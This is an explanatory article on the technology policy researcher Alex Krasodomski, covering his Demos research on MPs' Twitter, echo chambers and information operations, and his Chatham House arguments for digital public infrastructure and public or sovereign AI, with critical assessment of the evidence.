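# Alex Krasodomski on public-interest AI and the democratic governance of technology

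## His career and his research on politics online

Alex Krasodomski is a technology policy researcher who directs the Digital Society Programme at Chatham House, an international affairs think tank in London. He argues that democracies should build and own digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), as well as regulate the technology that private companies sell. He previously measured political conversation on social media for Demos, another London think tank, where he published as Alex Krasodomski-Jones.

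According to his Chatham House staff profile, *Alex Krasodomski*, he now works on state capacity (a government's ability to design, buy, build and maintain the technology it needs), feasible paths to global technology governance, and ways to bring public technology to market. His latest commentaries deal with the most powerful AI systems. In September, Krasodomski (2026) urged readers of *Is AI really getting out of control?* to take a warning from the US company Anthropic seriously, but not to let it become an excuse for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with China. In December, Krasodomski (2026) proposed in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, and added that it would need the support of both the United States and China.

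Several technical terms recur in this work. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Open-source software comes with code that anyone may read, change and reuse under its licence. An open-weight model's developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. The developer may still keep the training data and code private.

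Early in his time at Demos, Krasodomski worked in its Centre for the Analysis of Social Media (CASM), which brought together computer scientists and social scientists. POINT's *Alex Krasodomski Jones*, an early conference biography, describes him as a researcher on online extremism and digital politics who also advised companies and governments. By May 2017 he also managed the centre's data collection and analysis, and by October 2019 he was its director. He co-founded CASM Technology, an AI start-up, and led the Good Web Project, on what a democratic internet might look like. He was also research director of Demos until June 2022, though MIT Technology Review's *Alex Krasodomski*, a speaker's biography, calls the post "interim". He then worked at Chatham House, where SNF Dialogues' *Alex Krasodomski-Jones* gives his title as senior research associate, before becoming programme director.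 A contributor's note from Chatham House also lists him as a fellow of the Public AI Network, a coalition of researchers who want governments to invest in AI.

### How CASM read political Twitter

CASM's methods began as an attempt to borrow from marketing. Krasodomski told Martin Cooper, in an interview for BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, that Demos staff had watched social media grow and thought it might help with questions they already studied. Consumer brands were tracking what people said about their products online. Politicians admired the tools but would not use them because nobody could tell them how accurate the figures were, whose opinions they represented or how the software worked. Demos and the University of Sussex built CASM's own software, Method52, to academic standards that might satisfy politicians.

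Method52 sorts very large collections of text, and researchers can use it without technical training. The analyst chooses the categories, such as abusive and not abusive, and labels a small batch of tweets by hand, perhaps a hundred. The software finds statistical links between those labels and the words and word pairs in the tweets, then uses the links to label millions more. To check the results, the analyst labels another random sample of about 100 items, keeps it out of the training data, and compares those labels with the software's. Precision is the share of the software's selections that are correct. Recall is the share of all the correct items that the software selected. The F-score combines the two, normally as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either one is low.

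In *Signal and Noise*, Krasodomski-Jones (2017) applied this to a practical problem: members of Parliament (MPs) could not keep up with what people sent them on Twitter. Working with BCS, his team gathered every public tweet to or from an MP from 9 May to 18 August 2016, which included the referendum on leaving the European Union. Of the 650 MPs, 562 had active accounts. The team collected 11.4 million tweets from 891,000 accounts, about 110,000 a day, with more than 400,000 on the day of the referendum result. Three MPs received over 10,000 a day on average, while 18 received fewer than five.

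Simple filters removed most of the data by excluding tweets that were in other languages, came from abroad or linked to outside sites. This left 3.7 million tweets, or 1.7 million without duplicates. The team ran its classifiers on the full 3.7 million, including duplicates.

| Task | Result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Boo, cheer or neutral | About 1 million boos and 730,000 cheers | 66% |
| Abusive or not | 188,000 abusive tweets, 5% of the total | 87% |
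| Gender of the sender, or institution | 56% of accounts male, 33% female | About 85%, in a 2015 test on 2,500 users |
| Location | 37% of tweets placed in the UK | 80–90% |

Among tweets that took a side, 67.5% of those to Conservative MPs were boos, against 49.2% for Labour and 38.4% for the Scottish National Party (SNP). Individual MPs varied widely, with seven Conservatives meeting criticism 90% of the time and nine others less than 10%. Analysts also read 150 cheers and 150 boos. The largest group of cheers, 35%, thanked an MP for attending an event or promoted the visit. Nearly half the boos attacked the MP's personal conduct or were plain insults. Abusive tweets peaked at 7,300 on the day of the referendum result. Six MPs received abuse in one tweet out of ten, and 34 received none.

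The 66% figure is weaker than it looks. Just over half the tweets were classed as neutral, so a program that called everything neutral might have scored around 50%. A test sample of about 100 also gives a margin of error of roughly plus or minus nine percentage points. Krasodomski sensibly advised using such a classifier for overall proportions and never to pick out individual messages, but those proportions are reliable only if the errors roughly cancel out. There is no obvious reason why sarcasm, which he named as a particular difficulty, would cause errors equally often in both directions and for every party.

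Abuse was harder to classify because people disagreed about what counted as abuse. When the team showed audiences five tweets the software had classified, some people thought all five were abusive and others thought none were. The analysts decided to count personal insults but not forceful disagreement. They also ran the classifier only on the 478,000 tweets that contained a word from a list of offensive or judgemental terms, so it missed abuse that used none of those words. At 87% accuracy, it would mislabel roughly 60,000 of the 478,000 tweets.

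The printed figures also contain slips. MPs sent 25,000 tweets in the period, which Krasodomski gave as one for every 15 they received, but the totals work out at about one for every 450. None of this undermines the basic finding on volume, which rests on counting. The study cannot support claims about public opinion, because Twitter's users were, as he acknowledged, younger, better off and more urban than the country as a whole. He told Cooper that he used Twitter because politicians argued there and the company was open with its data.

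Krasodomski also concluded that existing platforms did not suit British politics, that the country would probably need a dedicated platform for digital democracy, and that technologists and MPs should build free, open-source tools for it together. The evidence for this was thin. Four MPs tried the prototype dashboards and gave informal feedback, but nobody measured whether the dashboards made them more responsive. His 2017 work already contained the idea that democratic institutions should build their own technology, which he later applied to AI.

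### Echo chambers

An echo chamber is an online setting in which people mostly meet opinions they already hold. In *Talking to Ourselves?*, Krasodomski-Jones (2017) tested for echo chambers among 2,000 Twitter users who openly supported the Conservatives, Labour, the SNP or the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union. He examined the news they shared and whom they replied to, mentioned and retweeted.

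All four groups favoured their own side, the smaller parties most of all. According to the Demos press release, preserved by Wired-Gov as *Online "echo chambers" most prominent at the political fringes* (2017), the ten accounts that SNP supporters retweeted most got 99% or 100% of their retweets from within the group. The share was 67% for the accounts most popular among Labour supporters and 42% for those most popular among Conservatives. Labour supporters also replied to their own side more, with 74% of their replies going to people who were also Labour, compared with 61% for Conservatives. News habits were less closed, as most users shared mainstream outlets and each party's supporters accounted for about a quarter of BBC links. Labour supporters tweeted stories from the right-leaning Telegraph (16%) more than Conservatives tweeted the left-leaning Guardian (11%), according to BetaNews'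 *Democracy 'threatened' by the social media echo chamber*.

Krasodomski called this a mixed picture but drew the fairly dark conclusion that the echo chamber threatens compromise and "some kind of shared reality and truth", which he considered central to democracy. The study is weak evidence for that. Few people declare a party on Twitter, and a control group who did not were far less interested in political news or politicians. The percentages also seem to leave out mentions of anyone outside the four party groups, and so most of Twitter. Conservatives' mentions, for example, went 49% to Conservatives, 26% to UKIP supporters, 14% to Labour and 11% to the SNP, which adds up to 100%. Finally, what people share is poor evidence of what they see, and it cannot be used to separate the effect of a platform's algorithm from the ordinary habit of talking to friends.

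Later researchers have been more sceptical of the idea of echo chambers. The Reuters Institute observed in a literature review that public discussion of them often departs from the scientific work, and that academics do not fully agree on what the term means. Surveys that cover a person's whole media diet, including newspapers and television, can produce quite different results from studies of one platform. In a nationally representative survey of 2,000 British internet users, people with an interest in politics and people with varied media diets tended to avoid echo chambers. Krasodomski's finding holds best for committed partisans on Twitter in the year of the referendum.

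### Conspiracy theories and information operations

Political extremism was his main research interest at CASM, and some of that work appeared elsewhere. The Wilfried Martens Centre, the think tank of the centre-right European People's Party, credits him with a policy brief on conspiracy theories in its author profile, *Alex Krasodomski-Jones*. The brief, *Suspicious minds*, compares conspiracy-minded Twitter accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland. The accounts took much the same positions as populist politicians on the mainstream media, corruption in government institutions and migration. Some users were active both at home and internationally, and he argued that their conspiratorial reading of events influences how populists treat the same issues. The overlap in themes doesn't establish that influence, since populists may supply the themes, or both groups may take them from the same news.

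Krasodomski wrote *Warring Songs*, which Demos published in May 2019, with Smith, Jones, Judson and Miller. They defined an information operation as a coordinated and covert attempt to manipulate an information environment by inauthentic means, for political or social ends. It has to be strategic and work through information alone, which excludes sabotage and electronic interference. They classified operations by aim, using 39 case studies from 19 countries, which the blog post *Information operations* (2019) summarises. Some operations try to make people more sympathetic in their beliefs or behaviour. Others try to keep opponents from taking part, spoil the places where people talk, or lower the quality of the information available.

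This definition distinguishes information operations from false statements. A network of fake accounts that circulates only accurate news stories may well be running an information operation, because it deceives people about who is speaking, while someone who passes on a mistaken rumour in good faith is not. Most of the 39 cases involved deception, but often about the source rather than the content. Ordinary campaigning is also coordinated and strategic, but the party or pressure group acts under its own name. The distinction is less clear when a legitimate party pays for support it does not declare, and the definition would then apply to the party as readily as to a foreign state. Because the classification is based on selected cases, it shows the forms such operations take but not how common they are or how often they succeed.

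In evidence to a House of Lords inquiry in October 2019, Krasodomski described "hysteria" over some aspects of Russian interference (Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2019). He thought that Russia had tried to influence the Brexit vote, presumably through money and older kinds of influence work, but that the online part "was not hugely significant". He was just as firm that outsiders could not be sure. Over the previous five or six years, with a few exceptions, his unit had found it steadily harder to see what was happening on the platforms as monitoring tools disappeared. He also objected to companies deciding for themselves what a public archive of political advertisements should contain.

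He also acknowledged that Demos had once told people to be more cynical about what they read online, and that this had "rather backfired" because people came to question everything. Caroline Elsom of the Centre for Policy Studies, a free-market think tank, told the same session that technology was on the whole good for democracy and that heavy regulation would hurt small firms more than large ones. Krasodomski replied by asking who decides what "good" looks like. He said Beijing, Moscow and Silicon Valley each had a vision of a positive internet, while Britain had spent ten years reacting to harms without one.

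He gave the committee the example of the online forum for supporters of his football club, Aston Villa. Members elected a couple of people to look after the community, and the others respected their decisions because they knew them. He compared this to community policing and described the large platforms' methods as top-down and almost authoritarian. A fan forum has far fewer members than Facebook, and they share a loyalty to the club, so the example proves little about whether the same approach would work on a large platform. It does show that his interest was moving from what people post to who runs the sites where they post it.

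### Generative AI and elections

Krasodomski has said little about generative AI and elections; his 2023 essay on AI and democracy is mainly part of his case for public AI. The evidence so far is consistent with the sceptical tone he took on Russia. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares predictions of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" with the elections of 2023 and 2024, when nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote, and argues that the alarm was overdone. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a May 2025 count by the International Panel on the Information Environment, which found 215 cases of election disinformation using deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people or events) across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. It also cites a review by Kapoor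 and Narayanan of 78 political uses of AI, which found no intent to deceive in 39.

Counts like these miss fakes that nobody reported, and they cover only one way AI could affect a vote. By 2026 researchers were paying more attention to another, the answers that chatbots give. In September 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, where Krasodomski is a fellow, reported in its *information warfare and online manipulation* that voters increasingly rely on AI for election questions, and raised concerns about accuracy. Carl Miller, his co-author on *Warring Songs*, has studied attempts to manipulate the models themselves. In *Information Warfare*, Miller describes a 2026 Demos report he wrote with Hannah Perry and Flynn Devine, which found that a Russian influence operation already under sanctions appeared favourably in the answers of five frontier models. In the terms of *Warring Songs*, that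 is an attack on the quality of available information, and a count of deepfakes would miss it. It is not yet known how many voters see such answers or whether the answers change anyone's vote.

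## A democratic internet and public digital infrastructure

Krasodomski had told the Lords that Britain lacked a positive vision of the internet, and the Good Web Project was Demos's attempt to supply one. CASM spent eighteen months on the single question of what a good internet would look like. Demos told Parliament in 2021, in written evidence on the draft Online Safety Bill, that its partners on the project were the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, the Alliance for Securing Democracy and Arena, a programme at Johns Hopkins University.

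In *The Good Web Project*, published in May 2022, Krasodomski-Jones (2022) extended that criticism to liberal democracies in general. He argued that they concentrated on removing harms while others built the future internet. He started instead from five things a democracy needs in order to work: public space, private space, good-quality information, freedom of expression and protection for human rights. Democracies had left some of these functions to "non-democratic actors" online. He recommended moving them into a layer of democratic infrastructure under public oversight or ownership.

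Part of that contest is over protocols, the technical rules by which computers exchange data. The Good Web Project's *Good foundations* examined two new ones, New IP, which the Chinese equipment maker Huawei developed, and DNS over HTTPS, which Mozilla and Cloudflare championed. DNS over HTTPS encrypts the request a device sends to find a website's address, which makes it harder for an internet provider to record which sites a customer visits or to block them. Engineers at a few companies can therefore change the balance between privacy and policing before most legislators have heard of the protocol. The project's *States, corporations, individuals and machines* compared proposals for dividing power online among the four groups in its title.

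"Oversight or ownership" covers two very different arrangements, a private platform with a strict regulator and a publicly owned forum, and Demos's advice on the bill was about the regulator. Krasodomski and four colleagues wanted the law to deal more with how platforms work than with individual posts. In their example, a politician takes part in a televised debate, and a platform could take 24 hours to remove an abusive post that thousands of people had already shared, or it could stop strangers from tagging her that night. They also wanted the government to frame the bill around what it wanted more of. A regulator could pursue that positive vision without building anything, so the contrast between regulating harms and building a good internet is less sharp than it appears in the 2022 report.

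### Anonymity and encryption

Anonymity is a hard case for the five criteria. An anonymous account that threatens an MP makes public space worse and may drive her out of it, but anonymity also lets a whistleblower or a gay teenager speak at all. Freedom of expression is at stake in both cases, and Krasodomski does not rank the criteria.

The question became urgent after a man murdered the MP David Amess in October 2021. Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, promised that the bill would end anonymous abuse. The Belfer Center's *Why online anonymity matters* objected that there was no sign that anonymous speech had played a part in the killing, and that the government had left companies to work out how to check identities. Krasodomski and his colleagues at Demos similarly defended privacy, pointing out that it often makes people safer by protecting them from hacking, fraud and the exposure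 of their personal details. They preferred design changes to unmasking users. For instance, a short delay before new accounts can post would slow down harassers who set up throwaway accounts, without asking anyone's name, though it would not stop patient ones.

Encrypted messaging is harder still to oversee. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so a public body can oversee the service's rules but not what people say on it. In 2021 Krasodomski and his colleagues criticised official guidance that suggested companies could switch this encryption off for children's accounts. In 2025, in the Chatham House paper discussed below, he and two co-authors cited Britain's disputes with Apple and WhatsApp over encryption as a sign of how technology can limit a state's sovereignty. The two positions are compatible, but they don't settle whether a minister should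 prioritise private space or state control.

### Who maintains open-source software

In 2023 Krasodomski proposed that democracies build their own infrastructure from digital public goods, which are openly licensed software, data and standards that any state may adopt and adapt. He made the case in *Laying the Foundation for the Future*, a brief written with David Eaves, who studies digital government at University College London, for the T20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20. They argued that discontent with private provision had reached boiling point, and blamed falling quality, the collection of personal data for advertising, and lock-in, where a customer cannot leave a supplier without great expense.

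Open-source software is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy, which is why governments short of money adopt it. But somebody has to keep fixing security holes and updating the code, and each government can leave that to the others, even when the sums are small. MOSIP, an open-source identity system, began with $28 million from the World Bank, the Gates Foundation, the Omidyar Network and others, and now costs $5–7 million a year to run, according to the economic chapter of the Chatham House paper. It has over 100 million users and has worked with more than 25 countries. Split evenly among 25, the running costs would come to $200,000–280,000 each, which most states could afford but none has to pay.

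Krasodomski and Eaves proposed that states move beyond "the habits of private procurement" and govern shared software together, with the G20 establishing the forums, standards and best practices. The proposal addresses coordination better than funding, since the G20 has no budget of its own and setting standards does not pay for development. Two years later, Krasodomski and his co-authors still found that open-source infrastructure had insufficient funding and no specific framework for cooperation. They suggested learning from Gavi, the vaccine alliance, as the Chatham House chapter on collaboration explains. Gavi is a better model because its members share the costs.

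Evidence on the benefits is limited. The Digital Public Goods Alliance promotes digital public goods, but its *Building Open Digital States* acknowledges that evidence of their real-world impact "has remained thin, and fragmented". T20's *Unpacking Digital Public Infrastructure*, another brief for the Indian G20, calls the dominant rhetoric uncritical.

### What counts as digital public infrastructure

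Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means open systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which public and private services run. These systems are interoperable, meaning they can work together and share data. In October 2025, Krasodomski and two Chatham House colleagues argued for DPI in *The case for expanding digital public infrastructure* (Wilkinson, Wilkinson and Krasodomski, 2025). The paper uses the term for the principles as well as the systems.

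A government department ordinarily buys an IT system for one service, often from a supplier it cannot easily leave, and the system does not connect to anything else. A British citizen has separate numbers for national insurance, passport, health service, driving licence and tax, and has to prove their identity repeatedly. Under a digital public infrastructure (DPI) approach, the state builds the identity check once and every service uses it. Rao and Eaves (2024), in *What is Digital Public Infrastructure and why does it matter?*, describe this as digitising a function of society instead of a particular service.

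The word "public" in digital public infrastructure (DPI) is ambiguous. The Digital Impact Alliance (DIAL, 2024) says most people take it to mean public purpose, not public ownership. DPI does not have to be open source either. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) recounts how G20 negotiators included proprietary systems in their agreed text because private interests mattered to many governments. Krasodomski and his co-authors are stricter. In the Chatham House chapter on public services, they warn against commercial software "masquerading as DPI" and give the NHS Federated Data Platform, which links health service data, as an example of software built without open principles.

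They are less strict when they count successes. Among the economic benefits of DPI, they list the contribution of M-PESA, a mobile payment system, to growth in Kenyan incomes between 2006 and 2013. But Safaricom, a telecoms company, runs M-PESA, so its success is good evidence that cheap digital payments help people, but not that a state should build the payment system.

### Pix and UPI

Brazil's Pix is a better test, because the central bank created and runs it. Banks and payment companies connect to the system so their customers can send one another money instantly. Merchants pay an average of 0.22% per transaction, against 2.2% for credit cards. Pix had 153 million users, according to the 2025 paper. At the paper's Chatham House launch, John Lloyd of the Digital Public Goods Alliance put the latest annual figure at 170 million, or essentially every adult in Brazil. Pix and India's Unified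 Payments Interface (UPI) together account for nearly two-thirds of the world's instant payments, according to *Digital Public Infrastructure and the Future of Digital Payments* (Mukherjee and Arkalji, 2026).

The fee comparison makes Pix look slightly better than it should, because a credit card also lends the customer money. A debit card would be a fairer comparison, but Pix's almost universal use is still hard to dismiss.

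Krasodomski and his co-authors call the National Payments Corporation of India, which developed UPI, state-owned. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), it is a non-profit company, and the central bank shares ownership with a group of banks. This matters for Krasodomski's wider argument that democracies should own technology, because one of the two biggest successes belongs to a public body, while the other, UPI, is a hybrid. Both have a public purpose and give competing firms access, so the record supports those features more strongly than it supports state ownership.

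The paper's broader economic claims need more caution. Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, cut the cost of checking a customer's identity from $10–12 to about 20 cents, and the number of Indian adults with bank accounts more than doubled between 2011 and 2021. Cheaper checks surely helped, but the government was also running a national campaign to open accounts. The paper also reports that countries with DPI in place before the pandemic reached three times as many people with emergency payments as countries without it, but governments able to build such systems were probably better at administration to begin with. The Center for Financial Inclusion's *DPI's Unspoken Trade-offs* (2025) credits Pix, UPI and Estonia's data exchange with real achievements, but under the heading "Momentum over Evidence".

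### Recommendations and the risk of failure

The closing chapter of the Chatham House paper has four recommendations:

- Political leaders should treat digital infrastructure as a strategic asset and give an institution the mandate to build it, such as a government department, a public–private taskforce or a board with legal powers to promote common standards.
- Governments should assess realistically what they can build at home, then recruit and train technical staff, pay them competitively and make procurement transparent.
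- They should choose early uses by weighing long-term savings against upfront costs, and copy systems that already work in similar countries.
- Once they have the capacity, they should join international networks such as 50-in-5, a campaign for 50 countries to introduce DPI within five years.

Many governments have fallen short of this. The IMF (2026) cites a UCL-led survey that found at least 64 national digital identity schemes, 97 payment systems and 103 data exchange platforms with the potential to become infrastructure. Few are widely used. Only about half the identity systems serve more than two public services, and South Africa has eight national data exchanges that operate in isolation. Buying every component of DPI does not guarantee that a government will get rid of the silos DPI was meant to replace.

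At the launch, David Lawrence of the Centre for British Progress offered one explanation, that the British Treasury wants a project fully costed from the start, which leaves little room to begin small, expand what works and cancel what doesn't. The paper's call for cost–benefit analysis could easily reinforce that habit. Its models for building capacity, the Large Hadron Collider and the Human Genome Project, are also a poor fit, because they were scientific projects that didn't have to keep a payment or identity service working every day for an entire population.

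Britain's 2025 plan for mandatory digital identity then tested the first recommendation. The authors welcomed the plan as the kind of political commitment DPI needs. They thought its stated use, checking people's right to work, was a concrete start, and saw potential in health care and tax. By the time of the launch, according to Lawrence, the plan had met a "huge backlash" and ministers had backtracked. He called it a perfect lesson in how not to do DPI.

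The authors acknowledge the reasons for such a backlash: digital payments are easier to monitor, a single identity could help a state profile its citizens, and police could use biometric data for facial recognition. The Chatham House introduction calls for transparency, ways to seek redress and protection for anonymity. But linking records creates both the savings and the danger. The authors reply that the present muddle is also unsafe, because it leaves copies of personal data in dozens of places. This is a good answer to concerns about theft but a weaker one to concerns about abuse by the state, since separate databases make such abuse harder.

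Their main practical remedy for Britain is a system like India's proposed Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, which would let people approve each use of their data through standard consent controls. But consent does not protect a worker who must show a digital identity to get a job, because that worker cannot refuse. Legal limits on which records the state may link would matter more.

Exclusion is a separate risk. Biometric Update's *DPI is the new global tech bet* quotes the researcher Yoon Jae Ro, who found persistent gaps in India between men and women, in digital skills and in access to devices. Ro warned that over-reliance on digital platforms could create "a new form of exclusion". Keeping offices open and paper forms available would reduce that risk but lose some of the savings.

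### Openness and dependence on suppliers

Krasodomski and his co-authors also promise countries more control over the technology they depend on. Openness does help with software, because a government that may change the code can hire another company to maintain it. Lloyd gave the example of Rwanda, which had a local firm, WiredIn, work on its payment system. WiredIn now sells its services to neighbouring countries.

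Open code still has to run on somebody's computers. Ukraine's Diia platform, which gives citizens access to public services, kept working after the Russian invasion of February 2022 because the government moved it to distributed cloud servers with help from US providers. The Chatham House chapter on resilience presents Diia as a success and acknowledges its dependence on those providers. Rowan Wilkinson also recommended Ukraine as a model for Britain in an interview with Seth for *Britain’s plans for digital IDs don’t go far enough* (2025). Open Future's *Why Digital Public Infrastructures* (2026) argues that the idea of DPI has centred too much on software and ignored hardware and social infrastructure.

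The 2025 paper partly concedes the point. It defines sovereignty as a country's capacity to build and shape the technology it depends on, and describes complete self-sufficiency as probably impossible even for the technological superpowers. It says governments must "temper their sovereign ambitions" in cloud computing, where the European project GAIA-X is nowhere near a viable alternative to Amazon or Microsoft. Foreign companies can also remain prominent through services built on public systems, as Google and Amazon do with their payment apps on UPI.

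Building a domestic system can also bring pressure from abroad. The US trade representative has opened an investigation into Pix, Brazil's payment system, and tried to liken it to an earlier case against China UnionPay, according to *Fintech regulation and digital sovereignty* from the Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy. The centre rejects the comparison because Pix is open to competing firms and is not a commercial monopoly. Brazil controls Pix but still has to defend it to the US government, and Brazilian exporters need the US market.

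## The case for public AI and sovereign AI

Krasodomski has argued since 2023 that democracies should own AI models, even though this is harder than owning a payment system. An AI model costs far more to build and can be out of date within months, whereas a payment system changes slowly and costs little to run once it works.

### What makes an AI system public

Krasodomski was one of eight contributors to a white paper in which the Public AI Network (2024) set three conditions for public AI. Everyone must be able to use it, free or at cost. The public must have ultimate control over its development. Its funding and governance must keep it available permanently, so that no private owner can close it off later. The last condition was a response to Twitter and Reddit, which built large communities on almost free access and then restricted it when investors wanted a return.

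Regulated private AI fails the test of control, because regulators can forbid a company from doing something, but the company still chooses what to build. Open-source AI can fail the test of access, since most people don't have the hardware to run a large model. The Public AI Network noted that public laboratories without public computing power have to give their models away, and hosting companies then profit from running them. National ownership isn't enough either, because a state can own a model that its citizens cannot use or influence.

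*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, sets out a six-level scale for how public an AI project is. The criteria are whether the project is open, serves public goals and is publicly controlled. That control can come through oversight or funding, so state ownership is not required.

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
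| 1 | Commercial components that anyone may use | PyTorch, a programming framework from Meta |
| 2 | Commercial platforms with a public-interest role | Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data |
| 3 | Public computing power | The EU's AI Factories |
| 4 | Publicly provided components, such as datasets | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech |
| 5 | Complete open systems that rely on commercial computers | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI |
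| 6 | Complete public systems | Alia, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center |

Open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek do fairly badly by these criteria. Their developers reveal little about the training data, and nobody is required to put the models to public use. The scale is useful for finding what a project lacks, but its ranking is debatable. Sieker and colleagues rank OLMo above Common Voice, even though they rate public control as high for datasets like Common Voice and low for the computing power behind OLMo. A project can therefore rank higher because it is more complete, even if it is no more public.

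### The 2023 essay

Krasodomski (2023), in *From risk to revolution*, made his own case about a month before Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It has four premises:

1. Private companies make decisions that need public legitimacy.
2. Governments have lost the ability to build technology.
3. Regulation alone will not restore it.
4. Public AI is feasible, especially if countries pool their resources.

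On legitimacy, Krasodomski argued that companies set the limits of speech and privacy in boardrooms and through app stores. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, had just co-written an article calling for AI companies to join international negotiations as equals. Krasodomski objected that the companies had no social contract or democratic mandate, though he still wanted governments to listen to them carefully. His premise about legitimacy is the easiest to accept, but it supports any route to accountability, including a strong regulator.

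Krasodomski's evidence for lost capacity was that industry produced 32 AI breakthroughs in 2022, academia three and government none. The figures come from Stanford University's annual AI Index, which counted significant machine-learning models, not breakthroughs in general. They show who trains notable models but are much weaker evidence of whether a ministry can run a good service that uses AI, which is the capacity most governments need. He blamed the decline on outsourcing and on budget cycles too slow for software that needs constant improvement.

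He argued that regulation could not reverse this, because rules for social media had taken decades and often turned out "unwieldy and half-baked". A government that builds nothing also loses skilled staff, which makes it more dependent on suppliers. He wanted the state to be a demanding customer as well as a builder. An AI tool that supports asylum decisions has to be far more accurate than one that recommends videos, so public procurement could create a market for trustworthy systems.

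One of his examples complicates the argument. He praised Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce when it was new. It later became the world's first AI safety institute, and the Public AI Network lists it as a public auditing service. Britain gained expertise there without owning a frontier model, so a government can rebuild some capacity by examining other people's technology.

To show that public AI was feasible, Krasodomski pointed to Togo, where the digital minister Cina Lawson oversaw a cash transfer programme during the pandemic. Her team built it from scratch in ten days, and it served a quarter of the population. However, the programme was closer to digital public infrastructure than to a large AI model, and it needed far less computing power.

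His other two examples were more relevant, but neither has made much progress. Sweden got its language model, GPT-SW3, but in August 2025 Tan, Jackson and colleagues named it in *Airbus for AI* among publicly funded models that were "not actually being used". They gave no usage figures and were promoting a different approach, but they support public AI and had no reason to understate what it had achieved.

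The CREATE AI Act would have set up a national research resource in the United States to give academics and start-ups computing power and data. Congress had not passed it when its term ended in January 2025, and House members reintroduced it that year. The resource opened without the act as a pilot, which the Public AI Network describes as a two-year scheme combining government resources with contributions from outside government. The pilot gave American researchers some of what Krasodomski wanted, but not the permanence that the network considers essential.

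### vTaiwan and Pol.is

Krasodomski also hoped that AI could improve how democracies make decisions, which he thought had barely changed in a century. His main example was vTaiwan, a neutral platform where politicians, academics, civil society groups and citizens discuss legislation. Its tools include Pol.is.

On Pol.is, people write short statements about an issue and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They cannot reply to each other, which removes much of the temptation to pick a fight. The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements with high support in every group. One way to score a statement is to multiply the groups' rates of agreement. With two groups of equal size, a statement that 70% of each group supports scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A statement with 100% support in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.40, although its overall support is also 70%.

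Krasodomski credited discussions on Pol.is with changing laws on subjects ranging from the ride-hailing app Uber to the sharing of intimate images without consent. He admitted that few others had taken up vTaiwan's methods. He also called experiments from Chile to Indonesia "enormously successful" but gave no results for them.

People choose to join vTaiwan's discussions, so agreement among them may not reflect agreement in the country. The statistical methods are fairly simple, and a parliament could use them without a national language model. This makes vTaiwan a better argument for democratic experiments than for public AI.

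### A BBC or an Airbus for AI

*Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) includes a design for a public AI institution called the British AI Corporation. Krasodomski edited the collection, but Brandon Jackson of the research group Metagov proposed the corporation. Jackson modelled it on the BBC, which Britain founded in 1922 in response to radio, then a new technology that worried the establishment.

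The corporation would be publicly owned. A charter would protect its independence, and its income would depend on how much people use it. It would pay for training data instead of scraping it from the internet, and would build tools that deal with public concerns such as privacy, job security and equality.

The BBC, however, began with a monopoly on British broadcasting. Jackson's corporation would have to compete with chatbots that people already use for free, while paying for data that its rivals often take without paying. Linking its income to use would also tempt its managers to offer the superficial entertainment he wants it to avoid.

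Jackson's later proposal, written with Joshua Tan, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle, relies on several countries instead of one. Middle powers would combine their existing projects in a Public AI Company, much as European governments combined their aircraft industries in Airbus. Each country would contribute a company such as Mistral or a public laboratory such as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. Together they would train the base models, share computers and offer customers a single product. Each would then adapt the models to its own language and run them in local data centres.

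They recommend starting with four laboratories, "not twenty", and building demand for existing open models before spending $2 billion on a new one. They also reject a research consortium modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which Krasodomski had suggested in 2023 as a way to pool capacity. In their view, research consortia have the wrong incentives for making products and too little access to capital.

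Their own figures show that the commercial route would be hard too. ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market in France, its home country.

### Four strategies for middle powers

By 2026 Krasodomski's joint work had moved from public AI to a more modest aim, sovereign AI. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House paper that lists him last of four authors, makes the case for it. Its introduction defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. Middle powers are countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still want to influence it.

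The four researchers compared national strategies and held workshops and informal interviews with people working on sovereign AI. They argue that even the superpowers cannot be fully self-sufficient in AI, because its supply chains are too interconnected. The 2025 paper on DPI also concluded that full self-sufficiency was impossible even for the superpowers. The Chatham House chapter on strategy describes four ways for middle powers to gain partial control.

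| Strategy | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips | The speciality loses its value, or a foreign company buys the firm |
| Align with one superpower | The United Arab Emirates (UAE), the first foreign partner in Stargate, a US data-centre project | The superpower's priorities change and the junior partner has no alternative |
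| Share resources with other countries | The EU, which pools supercomputers and research funding | Members fail to coordinate and still depend on US cloud companies |
| Hedge between suppliers | Japan, which combines US chips and cloud services with its own Japanese-language models | The system is complex to run, and one supplier gradually locks the country in |

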